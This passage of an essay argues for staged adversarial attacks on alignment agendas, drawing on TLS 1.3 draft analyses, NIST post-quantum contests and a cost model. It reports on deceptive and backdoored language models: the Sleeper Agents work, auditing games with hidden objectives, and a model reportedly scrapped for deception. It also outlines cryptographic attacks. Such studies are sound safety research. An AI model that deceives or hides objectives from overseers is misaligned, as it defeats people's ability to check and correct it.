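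A more secure way to format these messages existed by the time of TLS 1.1, but the IETF's TLS working group kept the old one so that new software would still work with earlier versions. Researchers revived Bleichenbacher's attack several times, including in 2016.

The designers of TLS 1.1 knew they had left a small difference in how long a server took to process certain messages. They didn't believe anyone could exploit it, but two researchers exploited it in 2013. Fixing it properly took about 500 lines of new code in OpenSSL, a widely used implementation.

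Even a timely correction could have little effect. TLS 1.0 had another weakness, which a cryptographer had noticed in a similar form in 1995. The working group removed it from TLS 1.1 in 2006, but so many sites still supported TLS 1.0 that hackers could exploit the weakness in 2011 with an attack called BEAST.

Van der Merwe concludes that people working on TLS seemed to need a working attack before they would replace a weak part. She calls the old cycle understandable because methods for analysing a protocol before release were much less developed then.

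### Attacking TLS 1.3 while it was a draft

The working group started on TLS 1.3 in 2014 and asked researchers to analyse its drafts before publication. *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3* (Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, 2016) studied the tenth draft with Tamarin, a program that helps researchers prove that a protocol has a security property or find an attack. The paper showed that the draft met its main goals.

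They then added a feature that the working group was planning. It let a server ask a client to prove its identity after their connection was already open. With this feature, an attacker could impersonate a client. In the researchers' example, Alice is an honest client, Bob runs the server and Charlie is the attacker:

1. Alice connects to Charlie, and Charlie connects to Bob. Each pair now shares a key for resuming its connection later.
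2. Alice resumes her connection. Charlie copies the random number she sends into his own resumption with Bob, then copies Bob's random number into his reply to Alice.
3. Bob asks Charlie to prove who he is. Charlie passes the request to Alice, who signs a hash, a short fingerprint of the messages in her handshake.
4. Charlie passes her signature to Bob, who now believes that Charlie is Alice.

Bob accepts the signature because the hash is the same in both connections. The handshakes differed only in their "Finished" messages, which depended on the keys, and the hash did not include those messages.

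Cremers and colleagues reported the attack to the working group at the end of October 2015. The eleventh draft included the Finished message in what the client signs. Someone had already proposed this change, but the group hadn't known it was essential. In *Revision 10*, his message to the group, Scott supported the change but added that the researchers were still trying to prove it was enough.

The timing was very good because the planned feature was specific enough to analyse but not yet in the draft. The working group could remove the flaw by changing a definition, without asking millions of sites to update their software.

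Other researchers' findings also led to changes, though the working group didn't fix everything.

| Drafts | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 7 onwards | Under a design the group was adapting, someone who could use a server's signing key just once might impersonate the server for a long time | Each signature now covers data from the current session |
| 10 | An attacker could impersonate a client under the planned feature | The client now signs the Finished message too |
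| 18 | An attacker could replay data that a client sent at the very start of a connection | The group added warnings |
| 18 and 21 | A client can't tell whether the server has accepted its proof of identity | The group left this to the designers of applications |

The last problem shows that an attack may only force people to decide what they want. Suppose a server stores data from identified clients in a secure database and everything else in an insecure log. A client sends its certificate, the server silently rejects it, and the client then sends confidential data that ends up in the log. Cremers and colleagues told the group they would prefer a fix, but the group decided against one. *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3* accepts that the behaviour does not directly violate the standard's stated requirements.

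Large changes to the drafts often made an analysis out of date within a few months. The model of draft 21 took about three months' work, most of it spent breaking the proof into pieces that the program could handle. The researchers reused this preparation when the draft changed instead of starting again. An alignment group could ask its attackers to write reusable tests for the same reason.

The comparison with earlier versions was not a controlled experiment, because the designers of TLS 1.3 also removed many old features and had better tools and more interested researchers. Van der Merwe helped write both Tamarin analyses, so her favourable account is not fully independent. But the impersonation attack is strong evidence that attacking a draft can find a serious flaw while it is still easy to remove.

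### After TLS 1.3 came out

The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018. In 2019, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described an attack called Selfie, which earlier work had missed because of a gap in the existing proofs. The attack applies when two devices share a key that they set up outside TLS and each may act as either client or server. An attacker can send one device's messages back to it, so that it connects to itself but treats the connection as one to its partner.

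A proof can also stop applying when someone changes the protocol. In the usual key exchange, Diffie–Hellman, each side chooses a secret number, a or b, and the two arrive at the same key because

(gᵃ)ᵇ = (gᵇ)ᵃ.

Machine-checked proofs of TLS 1.3 relied on this symmetry. ML-KEM, a newer method designed to resist quantum computers, doesn't have it, because one side creates a pair of keys and the other uses the public one to send a secret. *FATT Chance* (Kobeissi, 2026) therefore gives a new proof, which shows that ML-KEM alone protects a connection only while ML-KEM is unbroken, whereas a hybrid of ML-KEM and the older method is safe as long as either one holds. The hybrid was already in use when this proof appeared.

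A laboratory could make the same mistake by attacking an alignment method thoroughly on one model and then using it on a model with a different design, where an assumption behind the earlier result no longer holds.

The IETF TLS Working Group now has a procedure, described in *tls-fatt*, for deciding which changes to TLS need a formal analysis, though it is still developing the details. When the group adopts a proposal, its chairs decide whether to consult a panel of experts. They would probably do so for a change to how TLS derives its keys, but not for a change to a log format. The panel usually has a month to recommend no analysis, an updated pen-and-paper proof, or a model in a particular tool. If someone carries out an analysis, the panel reviews it during the group's final call for comments. The group may ignore the panel's advice, and it proceeds without it if the panel takes too long.

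*Extensions to TLS FATT Process* (Sardar, 2026) describes the difficulties as analysts see them, though Sardar accepts that authors probably have complaints too. Few people understand both TLS and the formal methods. One proposal's authors seemed ready for the final call before the chairs had announced which panel member would advise on it. Other working groups can also make changes related to TLS without consulting the panel. Sardar also gives an example where analysis was clearly worthwhile. It revealed vulnerabilities in a proposed extension, and the IETF set up a separate working group for the problem.

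### Commitments that should trigger an attack

Alignment has no standards body that adopts agendas, but people still make commitments that depend on them.

| Commitment | What becomes hard to undo | What critics should attack first |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory adopts a method in training | Its teams build later models and tools around the method | Whether the method works on the kind of model the laboratory will train |
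| A safety case cites a scheme | People approve a system because they trust the scheme | The exact claim that the safety case needs |
| A funder moves most of its money to one agenda | Rival groups close and their researchers find other work | The agenda's shared hypothesis |
| Other agendas assume that a scheme works | A single flaw could undermine all of them | The assumption in the form the other agendas use |

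The right-hand column matters because a scheme can survive one attack and still be unsuitable for a different commitment. For example, critics who attacked only the theorems about debate would not test the safety case's claim that a system stays honest once in use. A funder, by contrast, could survive the failure of one scheme but not the failure of the hypothesis behind all of them.

The group also needs time to use what it learns. Suppose a laboratory wants to adopt a method in January, an attack takes three months, and a serious repair usually takes six. The attack should start by the previous April. If it starts in October, the attackers will report their results just as the laboratory is due to begin training. By then, everyone involved will have a reason to call any flaw minor.

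If the method is still too vague to attack in April, the laboratory should postpone adopting it, just as a NASA project can't enter a review without the required design. If pressure from competitors makes the laboratory unwilling to wait, it could use the method in a small model first, or keep the safeguard that the method was supposed to replace.

### Anthropic's stress-testing team

Another solution is to have people whose ongoing job is to attack the work. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger announced that he was leading a new Alignment Stress-Testing team at Anthropic, whose other members at the time were Carson Denison and Monte MacDiarmid. Anthropic asked the team to red-team its alignment techniques and evaluations, and to show the company through experiments how its strategies could fail.

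The team assesses whether Anthropic's commitments, and the tests that decide whether it should pause work on a model, would be good enough. It does not run those tests itself. Its work is closer to attacking an agenda than that of most red teams, which look for bad behaviour in a particular model. Hubinger wrote that finding nothing after a serious effort would be some reassurance but no guarantee.

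The team's first large project was the "Sleeper Agents" paper. The researchers trained language models to behave deceptively in certain circumstances, and the deception survived standard safety training. This was a counterexample to the assumption that safety training would remove existing deception. It did not show that ordinary training would produce a deceptive model.

Hubinger also saw a danger in using these models to improve Anthropic's methods, because developers could end up with a technique that fixes the team's examples and little else. He thought the benefits outweighed this risk for the sleeper agents, but wanted to hold back other, more natural examples for testing. The chemical plant group could similarly ask its outsiders to keep several hidden leaks secret until the repairs are ready.

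In 2025, Samuel Marks and a large group of colleagues used an "auditing game" to study how well people can find such problems. They gave a language model a hidden objective and had teams search for it. The colleagues included Hubinger, Denison and MacDiarmid, according to the reference list of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025).

A game of this kind tests the attackers. When red-teamers find nothing wrong with an ordinary scheme, either the scheme is sound or the red-teamers are poor. If the organisers plant a flaw, they know there is something to find. Before an important commitment, a funder could give the attackers two versions of a scheme, one with a deliberate flaw. If they miss the flaw, finding nothing in the other version is not very reassuring. It is more reassuring if they catch the flaw, though planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

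### A test at the last gate

Many companies test a model most thoroughly just before they release it. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, failed at this stage. OpenAI scrapped it in autumn 2026 after tests showed it to be deceptive, The Information reported.

The tests gave OpenAI a reason not to release the model, but they didn't show which alignment agenda had failed, if any had. Developers combine many methods in one model, so a bad result could come from any of them, from their interaction, or from an error in the data. A passing result doesn't show that every method is sound either.

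To learn about a particular method, researchers would have to train otherwise similar models with and without it, then attack both. This is expensive at full size, so they would probably use smaller models and accept that the result might not hold for larger ones. The comparison is also much easier to arrange before the method becomes part of the company's standard training.

Passing the final test before release is also weak evidence because the test examines the model that exists now, while agendas often aim at systems that people can't supervise well. The reporter could pass every test at today's plant and still fail at a larger one, where the first model relies on concepts that no engineer understands.

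### Who should attack?

Insiders can start quickly because they know the design and can see unpublished work. David Matolcsi's critique of ARC's agenda drew on more than a year inside the organisation. But insiders may have friends on the project, and their employer can decide what they study and whether they publish it. Outsiders, such as the researchers who broke other teams' image defences, have less to lose if a scheme fails. But outsiders may waste months attacking claims the defenders never made.

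The TLS 1.3 researchers had some advantages of both. They worked at universities, but two of the four spent part of the project as interns at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Cremers and colleagues thanked members of the working group for many conversations that clarified the design. A laboratory could imitate this by giving independent critics access to its staff and internal documents, along with a written right to publish.

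People who want to do the work are harder to find. Some alignment researchers think that breaking proposals earns too little credit. Finding flaws in other people's ideas may just annoy them, while solving alignment would make someone famous. If most proposals are easy to break, breaking one doesn't show much talent either. One writer on LessWrong offered $1,000 to anyone who could change their mind, and nobody took up the offer.

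Others replied that Yudkowsky had built much of his reputation by breaking proposals, and that computer security has many respected people who do little else. Companies in that field pay for reports of flaws and publish rankings of the people who find them. One person's offer may have failed because few people saw it, or because $1,000 was too little for the work.

The history of TLS suggests that timing affects these rewards. When researchers could analyse the protocol only after release, they gained most by publishing a dramatic attack on something millions of people used. With TLS 1.3, they could publish in leading venues before release, and many of those papers reported mainly that the design was secure. A field that wants early attacks therefore has to give credit for careful attempts that fail. The plant group's bonus pays only for finding a hidden leak, so the group could add a fixed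 fee for a detailed report of everything the outsiders tried. Contests are another way to reward attackers.

### When dependence has no date

People can come to rely on something without anyone deciding that they should. After the BEAST attack in 2011, many websites protected themselves by switching to RC4, an older cipher that BEAST didn't affect. Cryptographers had known for years that RC4's output was not quite random. But each site switched separately, so no single decision could have prompted someone to attack RC4 beforehand.

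In 2013, researchers showed they could use the biases to recover the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. Their preferred attack would have taken about 2,000 hours, and many sites kept using the cipher. Van der Merwe cites a survey from February 2015 in which 74.5% of roughly 150,000 sites still allowed RC4. The IETF prohibited it in TLS that month.

Sparse autoencoders also spread through interpretability research one group at a time. A rule calling for adversarial scrutiny before a major commitment would probably not have applied to any of those groups, because none was committing the whole field.

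A funder could look for this kind of dependence by asking every group it supports, once a year, which unproven methods its work relies on. It might commission an attack on any method that five groups name, though the number five is arbitrary. The survey would miss methods that laboratories use privately and assumptions so common that nobody thinks to list them. For example, the twenty groups that checked their reporters against inspectors' answers might all leave out the inspectors. So the funder should also set a date for attacking each large agenda, whether or not anyone has reported depending on it.

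## How hard to attack at each stage: evidence from cryptographic contests

A funder that sets a date for an attack also has to decide how much effort to fund, from two critics working for an afternoon to a team working for a year. Cryptographers have the best available record of what different amounts of effort achieve, because they choose many of their standards through public contests. Entrants submit a complete design and state how hard it should be to break. Skilled people then attack it, since a good attack earns them publications and sometimes prizes. Their findings are public, so anyone can look up when each design failed.

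### From 69 designs to four

In December 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for new encryption and signature designs that would resist quantum computers, which could one day break the methods that protect most internet traffic. A signature lets the recipient of a message check who sent it.

NIST also defined a break as any attack that takes less computation than finding a key for AES-128, a standard cipher, according to the rule quoted in cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein's *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023). NIST estimated that finding such a key takes 2¹⁴³ elementary operations on an ordinary computer.

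| Round | Candidates at the start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First, from 2017 | 69 | Attackers broke 21, and NIST kept 26 designs, some of them mergers |
| Second, from January 2019 | 26 | NIST kept 15 |
| Third, from 2020 | 15 | NIST chose four for standards and sent four others to another round |
| Fourth, from July 2022 | 4 | Attackers broke one of them, SIKE, within a month |

Attackers broke the weakest entries almost at once. Bernstein and Lange (2020), in *Crypto horror stories*, count eight entries attacked by the end of 2017. Some first-round attacks needed hardly any computing. One forged signatures for the entry WalnutDSA in under a second, and another broke CFPKM in less time than the designers' own software took to run it.

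Designers could change their entries between rounds, and some teams merged. Round5, for example, combined an entry called Round2 with parts of HILA5, leaving out the parts that had allowed attackers to break HILA5. The team behind Picnic, a signature scheme, produced a version that avoided a known attack, and NIST took that version into the second round. Before the third round, NIST asked the teams to summarise the changes they expected to make, and Bernstein (2020), in *ROUND 2 OFFICIAL COMMENT*, replied publicly for the NTRU Prime team.

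These changes could also introduce weaknesses. Attackers broke revised versions of two signature schemes, qTESLA and MQDSS, with attacks that did not break the 2017 originals. A revised design therefore needs to be attacked again, as the drafts of TLS 1.3 did.

Shrinking the field should concentrate the attackers. If 100 attackers had spread evenly across the designs, each design would have had one or two in the first round, about four in the second and nearly seven in the third. It is harder to show that attackers did concentrate in this way. Bernstein offers it as a hypothesis and gives one suggestive example. Three similar signature schemes were open to the same attack, and the researchers who found it calculated how much computation it would take only for the scheme that NIST had kept. But the attack also applied to the two dropped schemes, so work on a surviving design can also test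 similar designs that were discarded.

### The second contest

NIST's first choices of signature schemes relied heavily on one kind of mathematics. In *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (2022), Alagic, Apon and colleagues announced a new call for schemes to make the collection more diverse.

That contest reached its third round on 14 May 2026. According to Encryption Consulting (2026), NIST spent 18 months on the second round and cut the field from 14 schemes to nine, which belong to four mathematical families. HSToday's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Cryptography Algorithms for Third Review* reports that the nine teams may submit changes again and that NIST expects the round to last about two years. On that schedule, the remaining schemes will get somewhat more time than the second round allowed.

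### Rainbow

Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed the signature scheme Rainbow in 2005. It is a more elaborate form of an older scheme, Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV). By early 2022, Rainbow had been public for about 17 years and was one of three signature finalists in NIST's first contest.

In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, Ward Beullens then recovered a secret key for the lowest security level of the second-round version in an average of 53 hours on a standard laptop. The Rainbow team had since made the scheme slightly larger, and he estimated that breaking the newer version would take about 256 times as much work, or roughly a year and a half on the same laptop. His attack lowered the best estimate for the newer version from 2¹²⁷ operations to 2⁶⁹. It weakened the higher security levels much less and remained impractical against them. Rainbow did not become a standard,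 and IBM Research's *Breaking Rainbow takes a weekend on a laptop* gives this attack as the reason.

Those 17 years included a long quiet period. Researchers worked actively on attacks in the early 2000s, but little seemed to change from 2008 until Rainbow entered the contest. Then several attacks improved in quick succession. The Rainbow team responded to one by raising the scheme's parameters slightly. In 2020, Beullens reduced the estimated computation needed for an attack at the lowest security level by a factor of about a million, but the team argued that Rainbow still met NIST's requirements. A dated record of these attacks would have shown the security margin shrinking well before the final break, and the same kind of record helps to judge an alignment agenda.

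Rainbow had been hard to attack partly because few people found it easy to think about. In *Improved Cryptanalysis of UOV and Rainbow*, Beullens (2020) described it more simply, hoping to make it "more approachable for cryptanalysts". He used that description in his 2022 attack.

### SIKE

David Jao and Luca De Feo published the method behind SIKE in 2011. It lets two people agree on a secret key by each taking a hidden walk through an enormous network of mathematical objects called elliptic curves. Both people must also publish some extra information about their walks for the method to work.

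NIST moved SIKE to the fourth round on 5 July 2022. On 30 July, Doge Protocol (2022), in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, alerted NIST's public forum to a paper by Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, who had broken SIKE's lowest security level in about 62 minutes on a single processor core. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, gives times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the higher levels. The same program took under five minutes to solve a Microsoft challenge with a $50,000 prize. By the time the paper appeared in a conference volume as Castryck and Decru's *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2023), breaking the lowest level took about ten minutes.

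Decru was trying to extend SIKE's underlying method to another kind of cryptography, not to break anything, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022). That failed, but it made him wonder whether his approach would work as an attack. He and Castryck searched the literature and found a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani published in 1997. Castryck said the attack then took them one or two days.

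So exploratory work uncovered what looks like a fatal flaw. Castryck told the magazine, "We killed one of our favorite systems." Other researchers soon published more general attacks that made a repair unlikely.

### Why did years of scrutiny miss these flaws?

Neither attack needed a quantum computer or recent mathematics. In principle, someone could have broken SIKE's method the year it appeared, because Kani's theorem was already 14 years old.

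The cryptographer Jonathan Katz suspected that fewer than 50 people in the world understood both the mathematics and the cryptography involved (StatNano, 2022). Even fewer may have been likely to find the flaw. Kristin Lauter, who helped develop this branch of cryptography, had also worked on the more complicated surfaces that the attack uses, but she told Quanta Magazine that it had not occurred to her to combine the two.

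Earlier attacks had exploited the part of the design that eventually failed. In 2016, researchers showed that the extra published information could help an attacker when someone reused a key, and others later used it to attack lopsided variants of the method. None of this broke SIKE itself, so its supporters could reasonably regard the attacks as limits on how to use the method. An alignment group could judge a counterexample similarly if it works only on an unusual version of its scheme, but the group should at least tell its attackers which part of the scheme the counterexample exploits.

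A second team found a similar attack on SIKE at nearly the same time. *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* notes that one member of that team, Luciano Maino, had been working with Castryck and Decru on a related project that used similar ideas. This connection makes the two discoveries weaker evidence that someone else would soon have found the flaw.

Attackers broke SIKE and Rainbow, but the research programmes behind them, which correspond to agendas in alignment, survived. Nine signature schemes are still in NIST's second contest in 2026. One of them, SQIsign, relies on the same kind of maps between elliptic curves as SIKE, and another, UOV, is the simpler scheme from which Rainbow was developed.

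### Bernstein's tally

Bernstein went back to the 69 original entries and checked which of them attackers had broken by 1 November 2023.

| Group of first-round entries | Entries | Known to be broken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Unbroken, and kept by NIST | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken, but dropped by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

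This count shows NIST keeping 28 of the original entries, not 26, because Bernstein lists merged entries separately. He counts an entry as broken if its smallest proposed version is known to be easier to break than AES-128. He treats doubtful cases as unbroken, so the true share of breakable designs could be much higher. But he looked only at the 2017 designs, so the table counts a scheme as broken even if the flaw was not fatal and its team later repaired it.

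Surprisingly, the entries NIST kept did worse than those it dropped. Bernstein calculated that choosing 28 of the 48 unbroken entries at random would have had less than a 1% chance of doing so badly. As he points out, that calculation treats the breaks as independent, but one paper broke four of the ten broken entries and another broke two, so the ten failures came from six attacks.

Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favoured fast designs, which may also be less secure. Or attackers may have concentrated on the designs NIST kept, in which case the other 20 look safer only because fewer people have tried to break them. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Bernstein had a stake in the contest as a member of the NTRU Prime team, whose entry was not among the four that NIST chose in 2022. But his counts are easy to check because he names every entry and every attack.

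### What survival is worth

The tally can also show how much confidence one round of attack should give. Suppose a share f of schemes are flawed, and attackers miss a flaw with probability m. Among the schemes that survive, the share with a flaw is

f × m / (f × m + 1 − f).

In Bernstein's data, f is at least 33/69. The first round missed 12 of the 33 flawed entries, so m is at least 12/33. The formula then gives 12/48, or 25%. A full round of public attack by experts was useful, but the result is far from reassuring because the known failure rate fell only from about a half to a quarter.

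How long a scheme has been public matters only through its effect on m, the amount of work spent attacking it. Suppose two schemes each have a 50% chance of being flawed, a month's work by one attacker has a 1% chance of finding a flaw if there is one, and nobody has found a flaw in either scheme. The first has been public for ten years, but people have spent only six months of work attacking it. They would probably have missed a flaw, so the chance that it has one is still about 48%. The second has been public for one year, but attackers have spent 200 months of work on it, so the chance that it has a flaw has fallen to about 12%.

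In practice, nobody knows the 1% figure. Bernstein discusses a model in which every cryptosystem breaks eventually and more searching makes a break steadily more likely. He objects that the model fits any outcome because it allows each system its own rate, so a break confirms the model and a system that holds is assumed to need more attention. SIKE shows how misleading an average rate could be, since 100 attackers who didn't know the relevant mathematics might have worked for years without getting closer to a break.

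A contest's rules also affect where attackers look. None of the breaks in Bernstein's tally came from a quantum attack, although the contest was about resisting quantum computers. He thinks the rules may be part of the reason. An attacker could win by beating either the non-quantum or the quantum cost of searching for an AES-128 key, and for nearly every entry the non-quantum target was closer. When one team found a faster non-quantum attack on a family of designs in 2020, it also estimated that a quantum version would beat earlier quantum attacks, but a detailed analysis took years to appear. Surviving such a contest is therefore stronger evidence that a design resists the attacks the rules rewarded than that it resists other attacks.

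For the chemical plant, the group therefore needs to know what the outsiders tried as well as how many weeks they worked. If they spent three months hiding leaks in pipes, the group has learned little about whether the reporter would hide a fault in the electrical system. The group also needs to know whether any of the outsiders understood how the first model represents the plant.

### AI attackers in 2026

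Some contest entries have always failed quickly, but in 2026 AI reduced the work of looking for flaws. *NGCC Round 1* (Ivezic, 2026) reports 104 public findings in the first three days of a Chinese contest for new cryptographic designs. An AI-assisted sweep found bugs in the candidates' code on the first day, and other researchers broke five of the designs on the second day. Bugs in code are usually repairable and may not affect the design, so the five breaks matter more than the total of 104.

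AI also found new ways to attack designs that had survived expert scrutiny. In July, about two months after NIST had moved the signature scheme HAWK into the third round of its second contest, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a previously unknown symmetry in it. The resulting attack recovered a key in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). The attack worked on a version meant as a challenge for attackers, and HAWK remained a candidate. The model also made an attack on a shortened form of AES-128 at least 200 times faster, though that attack is still impractical.

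The result with the widest implications, a new quantum attack found by an internal Anthropic model, came in November. It works on some hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST's main post-quantum standards rely on problems of this type. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, explains that the attack would need vastly more computation than older attacks to break the standards, but that making these designs larger would add much less security against quantum computers than people had believed. The group expects improvements to the attack soon and does not know whether they will threaten the standards.

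On Bernstein's account, the first contest had given people little reason to look for this kind of attack. The model also found no better attack, quantum or ordinary, on mainstream designs that use lattices without the extra structure. CIRG treats that failure as meaningful evidence that those designs are secure. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that three of the four papers Anthropic released support the security of lattice methods.

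By early December 2026, AI had therefore changed how much effort attacks take and how far they reach, but it had not broken NIST's post-quantum standards. A scheme's survival against human attackers until 2025 is now weaker evidence that it is secure, because a stronger kind of attacker exists and has had only months to work.

The public record may also become less complete. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on 5 December that unreleased models had found other cryptographic weaknesses, and that both labs withheld the methods. Labs have good reasons not to publish attacks on systems in use, but if withholding them becomes common, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a design has survived or someone has broken it and kept quiet.

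### A staging rule

The contests suggest that a field should first put a little effort into attacking each of many designs, then much more into attacking a few, and let designers make changes until a stated date in each round. The 21 failures in the first round show why low-effort attacks should come first. Reviewers don't need a year to reject a signature scheme if a laptop can forge its signatures in a second. Rainbow and SIKE show why the field also needs attacks that take more effort.

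Suppose an alignment funder has 20 schemes, each precise enough to attack. In the first stage, two critics spend a day on each scheme, perhaps with AI help, and the groups that proposed them get two months to make repairs. A critic then spends a month on each of eight schemes, followed by another period for repairs. Finally, a paid critic spends six months trying to break each of the last three, whose designs stay fixed during that time. The programme takes about 28 months of critics' work, whereas six months on every scheme would take 120.

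The main drawback is that sound schemes may be dropped. NIST dropped 20 entries that nobody had broken, and 18 of them were still unbroken almost five years later. It could accept this because it needed only a handful of standards and had many entries to choose from. An alignment funder may have only one scheme of a given kind, so wrongly rejecting it could end a whole approach. The funder should therefore drop a scheme in the first stage only if critics have found a specific flaw that the group could not repair in time. If too many schemes remain, the funder can postpone the costly attack on some of them without ending their grants.

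The funder should also avoid choosing three finalists that depend on the same assumption. For example, three reporters trained on inspectors' answers could all fail because of one hidden leak. NIST tried to keep a variety of designs as it reduced their number, and in 2026 CIRG urged it to standardise more kinds, including less efficient ones.

### How far the rule carries over

A contest needs an agreed definition of a break, and alignment doesn't have one. Even NIST's definition left room for dispute. The designers of Kyber, the encryption method that NIST chose in 2022, estimated that breaking its smallest version would take between 2¹³⁵ and 2¹⁶⁵ operations, a range that includes NIST's limit of 2¹⁴³. Alignment groups could each define failure for their own scheme, as the chemical plant group did when it promised a bonus for a denied leak. But schemes that promised less would then survive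 more easily, so a funder could not rank them by survival. The Alignment Research Center avoided this problem in its ELK prize by setting every entrant the same task.

The shortage of attackers is more serious. Cryptography has researchers around the world, and they still missed the flaw in SIKE for 11 years. An alignment scheme may have only three or four people who understand it, and some of them may have designed it. Staging helps them use their time well, but their failure to find a flaw would still be less reassuring than a large community's. Beullens's simpler description of Rainbow suggests that a group could cheaply improve its chances by paying someone to explain its scheme to people in neighbouring fields before the intensive stage begins, because the person who knows the theorem needed to break the scheme may never have heard of it.

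An attack on an alignment scheme can also be harder to reproduce than an attack on a cipher, because the scheme may behave differently on each new model and outsiders may have no access to the model on which it failed. A cipher specified in 2017 is the same today, so anyone can repeat an attack on it.

The post-quantum contest shared part of this problem, since its designers were preparing for machines that nobody had yet built. But physicists understand quantum computers well enough for cryptographers to estimate the computing resources an attack using one would need. Nobody can make a similar estimate for an AI system more capable than people. The funder should therefore budget for repeating the costly stage whenever a laboratory wants to use the scheme on a substantially different model.

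## Weighing the costs: a worked model of the switch

Attacking a scheme costs money and can end work that would have succeeded, but letting a scheme with a fatal flaw go forward can be worse. A small model can show how these downsides trade off and which matter most. Its numbers are invented for illustration, so a real group shouldn't base any decision on its results.

Assume that a scheme nobody attacks goes forward: its group keeps developing it, and other people may start to rely on it. The gain from attacking now is then

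(1 − p) × d × (L + R) − p × f × W − c

| Symbol | Meaning | In the chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the scheme is sound, meaning that it would work as it is or after repair | An honest reporter can be built this way |
| d | Chance that an attack finds a fatal flaw if there is one | The outsiders think of hiding a leak where inspectors never look |
| f | Chance that an attack makes the group drop a sound scheme | The group gives up over a problem that a penalty in training would have solved |
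| L | Loss avoided by finding the flaw now | Two more years of work, or an undetected leak |
| R | Value of what the flaw teaches | Other groups stop relying on inspectors' answers |
| W | Loss from dropping a sound scheme | Nobody else builds an honest reporter |
| c | Cost of the attack | The outsiders' pay and the group's time |

### An early attack and a later one

Suppose a group considers an attack on its scheme in the second month, when the scheme has a 10% chance of being sound. Because the scheme is still vague, critics would find a fatal flaw only 30% of the time, and they would talk the group out of a sound scheme half the time. Finding a flaw gains only 5, because many young schemes are abandoned for other reasons before anyone relies on them. Giving up a sound scheme loses 100, and the attack itself uses up 1. For now, assume that nobody learns anything useful from the flaw.

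The attack has a 27% chance of catching a flaw (0.9 × 0.3), for an average gain of 1.35. It also has a 5% chance of ending a sound scheme, for an average loss of 5. Running the attack uses another 1, so the group can expect to be worse off by 4.65.

A year later, the scheme is precise and the plant's owner is about to depend on it. A serious attack now costs 3, but it finds a fatal flaw 80% of the time and ends a sound scheme only 10% of the time. Finding the flaw saves 10.

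| | Early | Later | Early, with a useful lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| d | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| f | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| L | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| W | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| c | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Gain | −4.65 | +3.2 | +0.75 |

Most of these numbers change between the early attack and the later one, but some matter more than others. Lowering only f from 0.5 to 0.1 would improve the early result by 4, while raising only d to 0.8 would improve it by 2.25 and doubling only L would improve it by 1.35. With these numbers, a group that wants to benefit from criticism sooner should first make sure it won't drop a good scheme for a bad reason.

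In the last column, what people learn from an early attack is worth 20. For example, the outsiders might discover that any reporter trained on inspectors' answers can learn to imitate them, which could save several other groups a year's work. This makes the early attack slightly worthwhile, even though it is just as likely as before to end a sound scheme.

### What the two sides disagree about

People who want to protect young ideas and people who want to break them right away can agree on most of these numbers. Adam Shimi defended flawed proposals but would not have bet on any existing one. Paul Christiano tries to break his own schemes from the start and also expects most of them to fail. They disagree mainly about f and R.

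Someone who shares Shimi's view expects critics to make people abandon ideas that could have developed into something better, so f is high. Christiano can return to a scheme if the failure story turns out to be wrong, so f is low. He also tests his next scheme against each story, so R is high. The table gives the gain from the early attack for different values of f and R, with everything else unchanged.

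| | R = 0 | R = 10 | R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.5 | −4.65 | −1.95 | +0.75 |
| f = 0.25 | −2.15 | +0.55 | +3.25 |
| f = 0.1 | −0.65 | +2.05 | +4.75 |

The early attack breaks even when f = 0.035 + 0.027R. If researchers learn nothing from the flaw (R = 0), attacking early is worthwhile only if critics end less than 3.5% of sound schemes. If the lesson is worth 20 (R = 20), that limit rises to 57.5%.

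Both f and R depend partly on how a group works. If Curhan et al.'s results on cooperative criticism carry over to research, a colleague's attack would have a lower f than a rival's. A group can raise R by publishing an exact description of the flaw, so others can check their own schemes for it.

The chance that a scheme is sound could matter as much as f and R. If p is 1% instead of 10%, the early attack almost breaks even without any lesson, because there are so few sound schemes to lose. But losing a sound scheme is probably worse when they are that rare, and raising W from 100 to 1,000 to reflect that brings the result back to about −4.5. A pessimist therefore can't justify harsh early criticism just by pointing out that nearly every scheme fails.

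### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is the option to attack later. The formula compares attacking now only with never attacking, so a positive result doesn't mean that now is the best time. The early attack with a useful lesson gains 0.75, while the later attack gains 3.2 even if its lesson comes too late to help anyone. Attacking early is then better only if waiting would lose more than 2.45, for example through wasted work. If the lesson would still be worth 20 after a year, the later attack gains 17.6, and the loss from waiting would have to exceed 16.85 for the early attack to be better.

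These comparisons assume that the later attack happens. A group that waits may run out of money first, or find that too many people depend on the scheme for anyone to welcome criticism. A group can also attack twice, first lightly and then hard, as in cryptographic contests.

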